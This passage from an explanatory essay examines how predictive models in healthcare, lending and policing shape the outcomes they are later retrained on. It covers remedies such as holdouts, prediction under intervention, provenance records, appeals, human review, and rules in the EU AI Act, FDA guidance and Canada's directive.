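*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4 of the tool, built from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors were already acting on version 3 during those years, so version 4 could go wrong in the same way as the retrained sepsis model. If version 3 gave some patients a 40% risk and extra care from their GPs cut it to 25%, version 4 would predict 25%, and GPs who relied on it might stop that care.

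The researchers had no holdout because Version 3 was so widely available that they could no longer observe how the health service worked without it. They proposed giving GPs the higher of the two scores, which in this example is 40%. This would make the scores slightly less accurate and less well calibrated, but GPs would not be told that a patient was safe when the risk looked low only because earlier care had worked.

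This is a sensible stopgap when a score prompts people to prevent the outcome it predicts. It would not help with self-fulfilling predictions, because the higher score might be the one that caused the harm. It also preserves version 3's overestimates, and version 3 becomes more dated every year. The researchers described the underestimate as a potential hazard but did not measure its size.

Keeping version 3 on its own would also mean missing more patients at risk. The 50,000 people whom version 4 ranked as most at risk included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission than version 3's top 50,000 did. According to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated page by the team behind the score, Public Health Scotland will soon replace version 3 with version 4. The team has also studied the ethics of holdouts, including whether patients should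 give consent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend planning how to update a score before anyone starts using it, which is also when a holdout is easiest to set up.

### Predicting what a treatment would do

Most medical models predict what will happen to a patient under whatever care similar patients received in the past. A hospital could instead use a model that predicts the outcome under each treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. In the radiotherapy example, this would show the hospital who needed the treatment. The model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for patients with fast-growing tumours, and perhaps 70% either way for the others.

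This changes what the institution adopts. It also makes retraining safer, because the model takes the treatment into account. If more patients die after losing radiotherapy, their deaths count as evidence about patients without radiotherapy. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that lenders use the same idea and predict a borrower's risk at a stated interest rate.

Suitable data is hard to get. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that these models need either large, detailed randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave radiotherapy to patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded how strong they looked, the model would overestimate how much the radiotherapy helped them survive. One way to adjust for the differences that doctors did record is to give more weight to patients who got a treatment that people like them rarely received,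 which is similar to reweighting crime records. But no weighting would help the hospital in the example, because it had treated everyone and had no untreated patients for comparison.

The best test is a trial of the policy itself, such as the randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, in which only some caregivers have access to the model. Such a trial would have revealed the harm that the AUC did not show in the radiotherapy example. It can also serve as a holdout, because the hospital can train its next model on the patients whose caregivers had no access.

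Balcarcel and colleagues write that such trials are expensive, can take several years and are sometimes unethical. They add that by the time a trial ends, patients and treatments may have changed so much that the model needs updating and testing again, and that the result may not apply to other hospitals.

Even a successful trial shows only that patients did better than under the previous policy. If a hospital has always undertreated one group of patients, a model that continues to undertreat them but improves care for everyone else would pass the trial.

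### Measuring the feedback

An institution can use Hardt's method of estimating the feedback strength, β, from three successive models to measure how much of an outcome it is causing and decide whether to act. The method does not itself break the cycle. It requires little more than keeping the old models, but a recession between two rounds can distort the estimate.

Hardt's equations show why. Without regularisation, the method relies on the first term of

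latest change in the estimate = new β × previous change + change in β × first estimate + change in the stable signal

A recession changes the stable signal, which is the third term. The second term matters if borrowers become more sensitive to high rates, for instance because they have used up their savings. Suppose that β for the first group of borrowers rises from 0.6 to 0.65 between two rounds of retraining. The lender's three estimates are then 20%, 16% and 14.4%. The estimate fell by 4 points and then by 1.6, so the method gives a β of 1.6/4, or 0.4. The feedback has become stronger, but the lender would conclude that it was weaker than even the original 0.6.

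These errors grow as a model approaches its stable point. A disturbance of one percentage point shifts the estimate of β by 0.25 if the previous change was 4 points, but by 2 if the previous change was half a point.

A holdout avoids much of this problem because it measures both groups in the same year. Suppose that 20% of the second group default when charged the interest rate the model recommends, while 4% of a randomly chosen holdout default when charged the ordinary rate. The model's prediction of 20% has added 16 percentage points to the share who default, so β is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. A recession that added one point to both groups would leave the difference at 16 points. A holdout also works after the model has settled, when Hardt's method can't be used.

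*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a different measure, the share of people in a sample who changed their behaviour because of a prediction. For a navigation app, this is the share of drivers who took a different route. It can be used to limit how wrong a retrained model might be about the whole population. The measure suits cases where the change in behaviour is visible. It is less suited to lending, because a lender can see who defaulted but not which of them would have repaid at a lower rate.

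### Keeping records, and keeping old data

All these methods depend on knowing how each case got into the data. The invented lender would need to store each applicant's score, the version of the model that produced it and the rate the lender charged. It would also need to mark the loans it approved at random and the borrowers it held out. Otherwise, whoever trains the next model couldn't tell those cases from the rest.

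Such records, known as data provenance, don't break a link in the cycle on their own. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that hospitals often don't record that a score led to a treatment. Even when they do, it is hard to tell how much the score influenced the decision, because the doctor might have prescribed the same drug without it.

An institution can also keep data from before it had a model and train on them. This avoids the model's influence, but earlier scores or treatment decisions may already have affected the data. When Liley and colleagues treated version 3 of SPARRA as a measure of risk without a score, they ignored the effects of earlier versions, which had been in use since 2006 and covered less than 30% of the population. Some women in the data behind the pre-eclampsia score may already have been taking aspirin because a doctor was worried about them.

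Data also go out of date, though not always quickly. Liley and colleagues trained a test model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy when they applied it to patients' newer records at five dates between 2015 and 2017. But scores that they calculated once and never updated gradually became less accurate, because people's health had changed. Data from before the Covid-19 pandemic could be a poorer guide to hospital admissions after it.

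Old records also reflect past harm. If a hospital used to undertreat some patients, a model trained on data from that period will accurately predict poor outcomes for them. Data from before the invented lender used its model would contain none of the defaults the model caused, but would still reflect any prejudice among the loan officers who made the decisions then.

### Choosing the reference

Each method corrects the data towards a state of the world that somebody has to choose. Ensign and colleagues aim to give each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. A city could instead send officers where they would prevent the most harm. SPARRA's developers chose to predict a patient's risk of admission under normal medical care when no score is used. They could have chosen the risk under the best care available, which would show how many admissions the health service could avoid.

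Better data would not settle which default rate a lender should use as its baseline. Among the borrowers whom past discrimination had left with fewer savings, 8% defaulted at the ordinary interest rate, compared with 4% of everyone else. A well-run holdout would measure both figures correctly, but the lender would still have to decide whether to treat 8% as simply this group's risk or to compare it with the 4% the group might have had without the discrimination.

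## Breaking the cycle in institutions and law

An institution that knows how to break the cycle may have no reason to do so. The invented lender, for example, would lose interest income by running a holdout. A law can require institutions to look for feedback loops. Institutions can also change how staff use a model's output and what they compare the model's results with.

### The European rule on feedback loops

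Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must remove or minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" (European Commission, *Article 15*) and take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, education, law enforcement, and pricing life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). AI in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Rent-setting software is not on the list, so the rule would probably not cover RealPage's products.

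The rule clearly covers a system that updates itself after every case. It is less clear whether the rule covers the invented lender, which uses a fixed model for a year and then trains another. Its lawyers could say that each model stops learning before release. A regulator could reply that the Act governs whole systems, and that a scoring system keeps learning if the lender retrains its model every year. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports that the Commission plans to publish guidance on the high-risk obligations, which may settle the question.

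Other parts of the Act narrow the gap. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs, and it also covers systems that don't keep learning. Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. But retraining makes the lender's model accurate, so this requirement would not expose the harm.

A loop can also run through two institutions. Suppose the lender's high rates cause defaults, a credit bureau records them, and a second lender trains its model on the bureau's files. The first lender's outputs have then shaped the second lender's training data, but neither lender controls the whole loop. Article 15(4) does not specify whose "future operations" count. Even a conscientious second lender could not tell which defaults followed a high rate set by another lender's model.

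The word "biased" may be a bigger problem than either of these gaps. The lender's final model predicts that 20% of the second group will default, and 20% do, so the lender could argue that the output is not biased. To rebut this, a regulator would need to show that the lender's rates caused most of the defaults. That would take a comparison, such as a holdout, which Article 15(4) does not explicitly require.

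### What applies in December 2026

Article 15(4) does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed it through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| Obligation under the AI Act | Starting date |
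|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by existing systems) |
| Bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 15(4) and other high-risk rules, for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
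| The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining. A lender that introduced its system in November 2027 might therefore argue that it could keep retraining the same design without ever complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

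Delay is a particular problem with feedback loops. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention in a complex system can weaken over time, because regulators may understand the harm only when it is too late to prevent it. A lender that retrains its model every year until the rule applies also moves closer to a stable point, where comparing one year's model with the next no longer reveals the feedback.

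Two measures already in force may help. The marking requirement should make it easier for developers to keep synthetic text out of their training data, although it won't identify a report that a loan officer wrote but that repeats a chatbot's opinion. The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender could use such data to check whether its rates harm one group more than another.

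The high-risk rules will also require developers to keep a system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Six months would often be too short, since an employer might need two years to learn how the people its software recommended have performed.

### Advance plans for medical AI

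The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review retraining before it happens. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

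The changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The manufacturer should state what would trigger retraining, which parts of the model may change, and how it will keep its test data separate. Unlike Article 15(4), these plans clearly cover models retrained in batches. But the guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can instead submit each change separately.

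Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, an intensive-care alarm that warns staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. This aim is reasonable, but the cycle could keep the manufacturer from achieving it.

Suppose the alarm sounds for 100 patients, of whom 60 would become unstable without treatment. Staff respond to every alarm and prevent 40 of those 60 emergencies. The records then show 20 emergencies and 80 apparent false alarms, although only 40 of the alarms were false. A model retrained on these records would learn not to sound the alarm for patients like those the first model had helped to save. Test data from the same wards would contain the same mistake, so the new model could pass its tests.

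The manufacturer could avoid this by testing the new model on patients treated by staff who had not seen the alarm. The FDA could ask for such a test when it reviews a plan, because the plan should explain how the manufacturer determines the right answer for each case.

Some medical software needs no plan because the FDA does not regulate it as a device. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the new version no longer discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, as a factor in deciding what to regulate. More software may therefore escape review even if doctors are likely to follow its advice without checking it.

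### Canada's rule for government decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and covers the federal government's own systems. Before a department uses a system to make or support administrative decisions, it must publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact. The department must monitor the system's outcomes and update the assessment if the system's function or scope changes. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

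The directive focuses on outcomes, which makes it better suited to addressing the cycle than a test of accuracy, and it applies whether or not a system keeps learning. But each department assesses itself and decides which outcomes are unexpected. If a welfare office sends investigators to one group and finds most of the fraud there, it may not consider that result unexpected. To notice the cycle, it would also have to investigate some people the system did not flag.

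### Appeals as a source of corrected data

An appeal can bring in information that neither the model nor its user had. If the institution corrects its records after a successful appeal, the next model can learn from the mistake. Appeals can expose many errors. When patients or their doctors appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers overturned 97% of them. It is not known whether those reversals ever reached a model's training data.

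But most people who receive a wrong decision may never appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 400 of them wrongly. Only 100 patients appeal, and 97 of them win. If the insurer corrects those 97 records and assumes that the other refusals were right, its next model will learn from 303 wrong refusals. The insurer will also estimate that 9.7% of its refusals were wrong, when the true figure is 40%.

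The insurer could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In this example, reviewers would overturn about a third of the sample, which suggests roughly 300 more mistakes among the 900. The sample would also include people who lack the time, money or medical support to appeal, and who would otherwise get the fewest corrections.

Appeals are less useful when the record is accurate. A borrower who defaulted because of a high interest rate can't ask the lender to correct the default, because it happened. An appeal against the rate before the borrower misses a payment would be more useful. If the appeal succeeded, the lender would find out how that borrower managed at the ordinary rate.

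### Human review that can change the decision

Human oversight often turns into routine approval. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to examine a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payments for routine tests.

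Giving reviewers more time might not be enough if they have lost the skill to disagree with the model. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a hospital where junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI system has already annotated, while senior ones fall out of practice. Both groups would then miss more of the errors that the system misses. This hypothetical example suggests that reviewers should regularly judge some cases without seeing the model's output.

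An institution can also test its reviewers by mixing, say, 50 cases with deliberately wrong outputs into a week's work and removing them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers approve 45 of the 50, their signatures are a weak safeguard. Managers should also stop penalising staff for departing from the model, since extra time does little to help reviewers who fear dismissal for disagreeing with it.

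For some biometric identification systems, the AI Act will require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of errors independently will together catch 51%, but they will catch little more than 30% if the second usually accepts the first one's decision. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks are disproportionate under the law, although a mistake in those areas can deprive someone of their freedom.

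Careful review costs money, and reviewers can be wrong. In one American city, most of the judges who overrode an algorithm were wrong. Kolt and colleagues think that manual oversight may not work at the scale of some AI systems and that automated oversight may become necessary. But an automated reviewer trained on the same records would probably accept the same baseline. A better compromise may be to review a small random sample thoroughly and compare the reviewers' decisions with what happens later. The comparison would show whether their overrides improved decisions.

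### Expiry dates

An institution usually keeps using a model until somebody makes a case for stopping. If permission to use the model had an expiry date, somebody would have to justify renewing it. This could weaken a harmful baseline, because staff would have to ask what they would do without the model.

There seems to be little direct evidence on expiry dates for predictive models, and experience with laws is not encouraging. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 sections of the Patriot Act of 2001, which expanded government surveillance, but made 14 of those sections permanent in 2006. Renewal can become another routine approval, especially if the main evidence is the model's accuracy, because the lender's model at its stable point would pass an accuracy test every year.

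The review therefore needs a comparison that the model has not affected, and the institution should choose it before deploying the model. The lender could commit to comparing each group's defaults with those in a holdout group charged the ordinary rate. If far more borrowers defaulted with the model than without it, the model's accuracy alone would not justify renewing it.

Withdrawing a useful model could also harm people. If Scotland's hospital admission score expired, GPs might miss patients who need extra care. An institution could reduce this risk by starting the review months early and preparing a fallback, such as an older score or a simple checklist.

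The AI Act sets no general expiry date for high-risk systems. Some systems need a certificate from an outside assessor, and these certificates expire. But among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve such assessors. Developers of credit and hiring systems will assess their own systems.

### Outcome statistics from outside the institution

The measures described so far rely mostly on records created by the institution using the model. Independent statistics avoid this dependence. A crime survey can reach victims who never called the police, and a hospital can record that a patient came back after an insurer stopped paying for a nursing home. If the insurer's own figures improved while more patients returned to hospital, there would be less reason to attribute its savings to efficiency.

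The AI Act will require developers to monitor their own high-risk systems after release, so the monitoring will not be independent. The 2026 amendment dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask regulators for documents about a system, and regulators can request those documents from its developer or user. The documents may reveal what an institution knows, but not harms it never recorded.

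Independent figures don't show what caused a change. A national rise in defaults could come from a recession, and if every lender uses the same model, the national figures will include the model's effects too. Surveys are also too coarse for many decisions. Bogotá's survey covered whole districts, but police have to decide which streets to patrol.

Timing can help with the first problem. If a regulator collects figures before lenders adopt a model, and lenders then introduce it in different regions at different times, the regulator can see whether defaults rise first in the regions that used it first. Even coarse figures can show that something is wrong, as Bogotá's did for districts with many victims but few reports.

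### Using more than one model

Lenders with different models can expose each other's mistakes, because an applicant one lender wrongly rejects may repay a loan from another. A single large institution could get some of the same benefit by randomly assigning applicants to two models and comparing the results.

Two models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kolt and colleagues warn that failures can be correlated when many systems rely on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. If two models make identical mistakes, an institution can't avoid those mistakes by switching from one to the other.

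An institution can't fully measure this overlap from its own records, because it never sees how applicants that both models reject would have done. To find out, it would still need to approve a few of them at random. It can also make the models less alike by training them on different data, such as bank payments for one and credit files for the other.

If a second model is less accurate, some people will get worse decisions than the better model would have given them. This may be worth accepting for loans, where a wrong rejection can go undetected indefinitely. It is harder to justify in a medical emergency if doctors already have good evidence about which model works better.

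### Why a cycle can continue after the harm is known

Knowing about a harm does not give an institution a reason to stop causing it. Suppose the invented lender makes 1,000 one-year loans of $1,000 to the second group and loses $500 on each default:

| | Ordinary rate (10%) | Model's rate (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 40 | 200 |
| Interest from those who repay | $96,000 | $240,000 |
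| Losses on defaults | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Lender's surplus before other costs | $76,000 | $140,000 |

The lender earns $64,000 more at the higher rate, which causes 160 additional defaults, so it could measure the feedback perfectly and still keep that rate. Competition might bring the rate down, but these borrowers have few alternatives. The ordinary rate would be equally profitable only if each additional default cost the lender another $400, perhaps through compensation or a fine.

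Collecting better evidence can also be a bad investment for a single lender. If it lends to a group that other lenders reject, it bears the losses from those who default. Its competitors can then see in the credit files who repaid and offer those people cheaper loans. Every lender would benefit from the information, but each may be unwilling to pay for it alone. A regulator could require them all to share the cost.

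A holdout also creates a legal risk for the lender, because borrowers could use the results in court to show how many defaults it caused. The lender's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody measure this. A law that punished only known harms would strengthen that preference. Requiring the measurement by law would remove the advantage of avoiding it.

Public officials have different incentives. An official who turns off a welfare office's fraud model may get the blame if a large fraud follows. If the office keeps the model and investigates hundreds of honest people, the supplier, the managers and the staff who followed the score share the responsibility. Just before elections, American judges are more willing to follow advice to detain people, which suggests that fear of blame can affect decisions.

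Correcting a baseline can also take something away from people who did nothing wrong. For example, race-neutral lung-function equations would reduce total disability payments to white veterans, some of whom would have good reason to object. A government could make the change easier by protecting existing payments for a time, though that would cost more.
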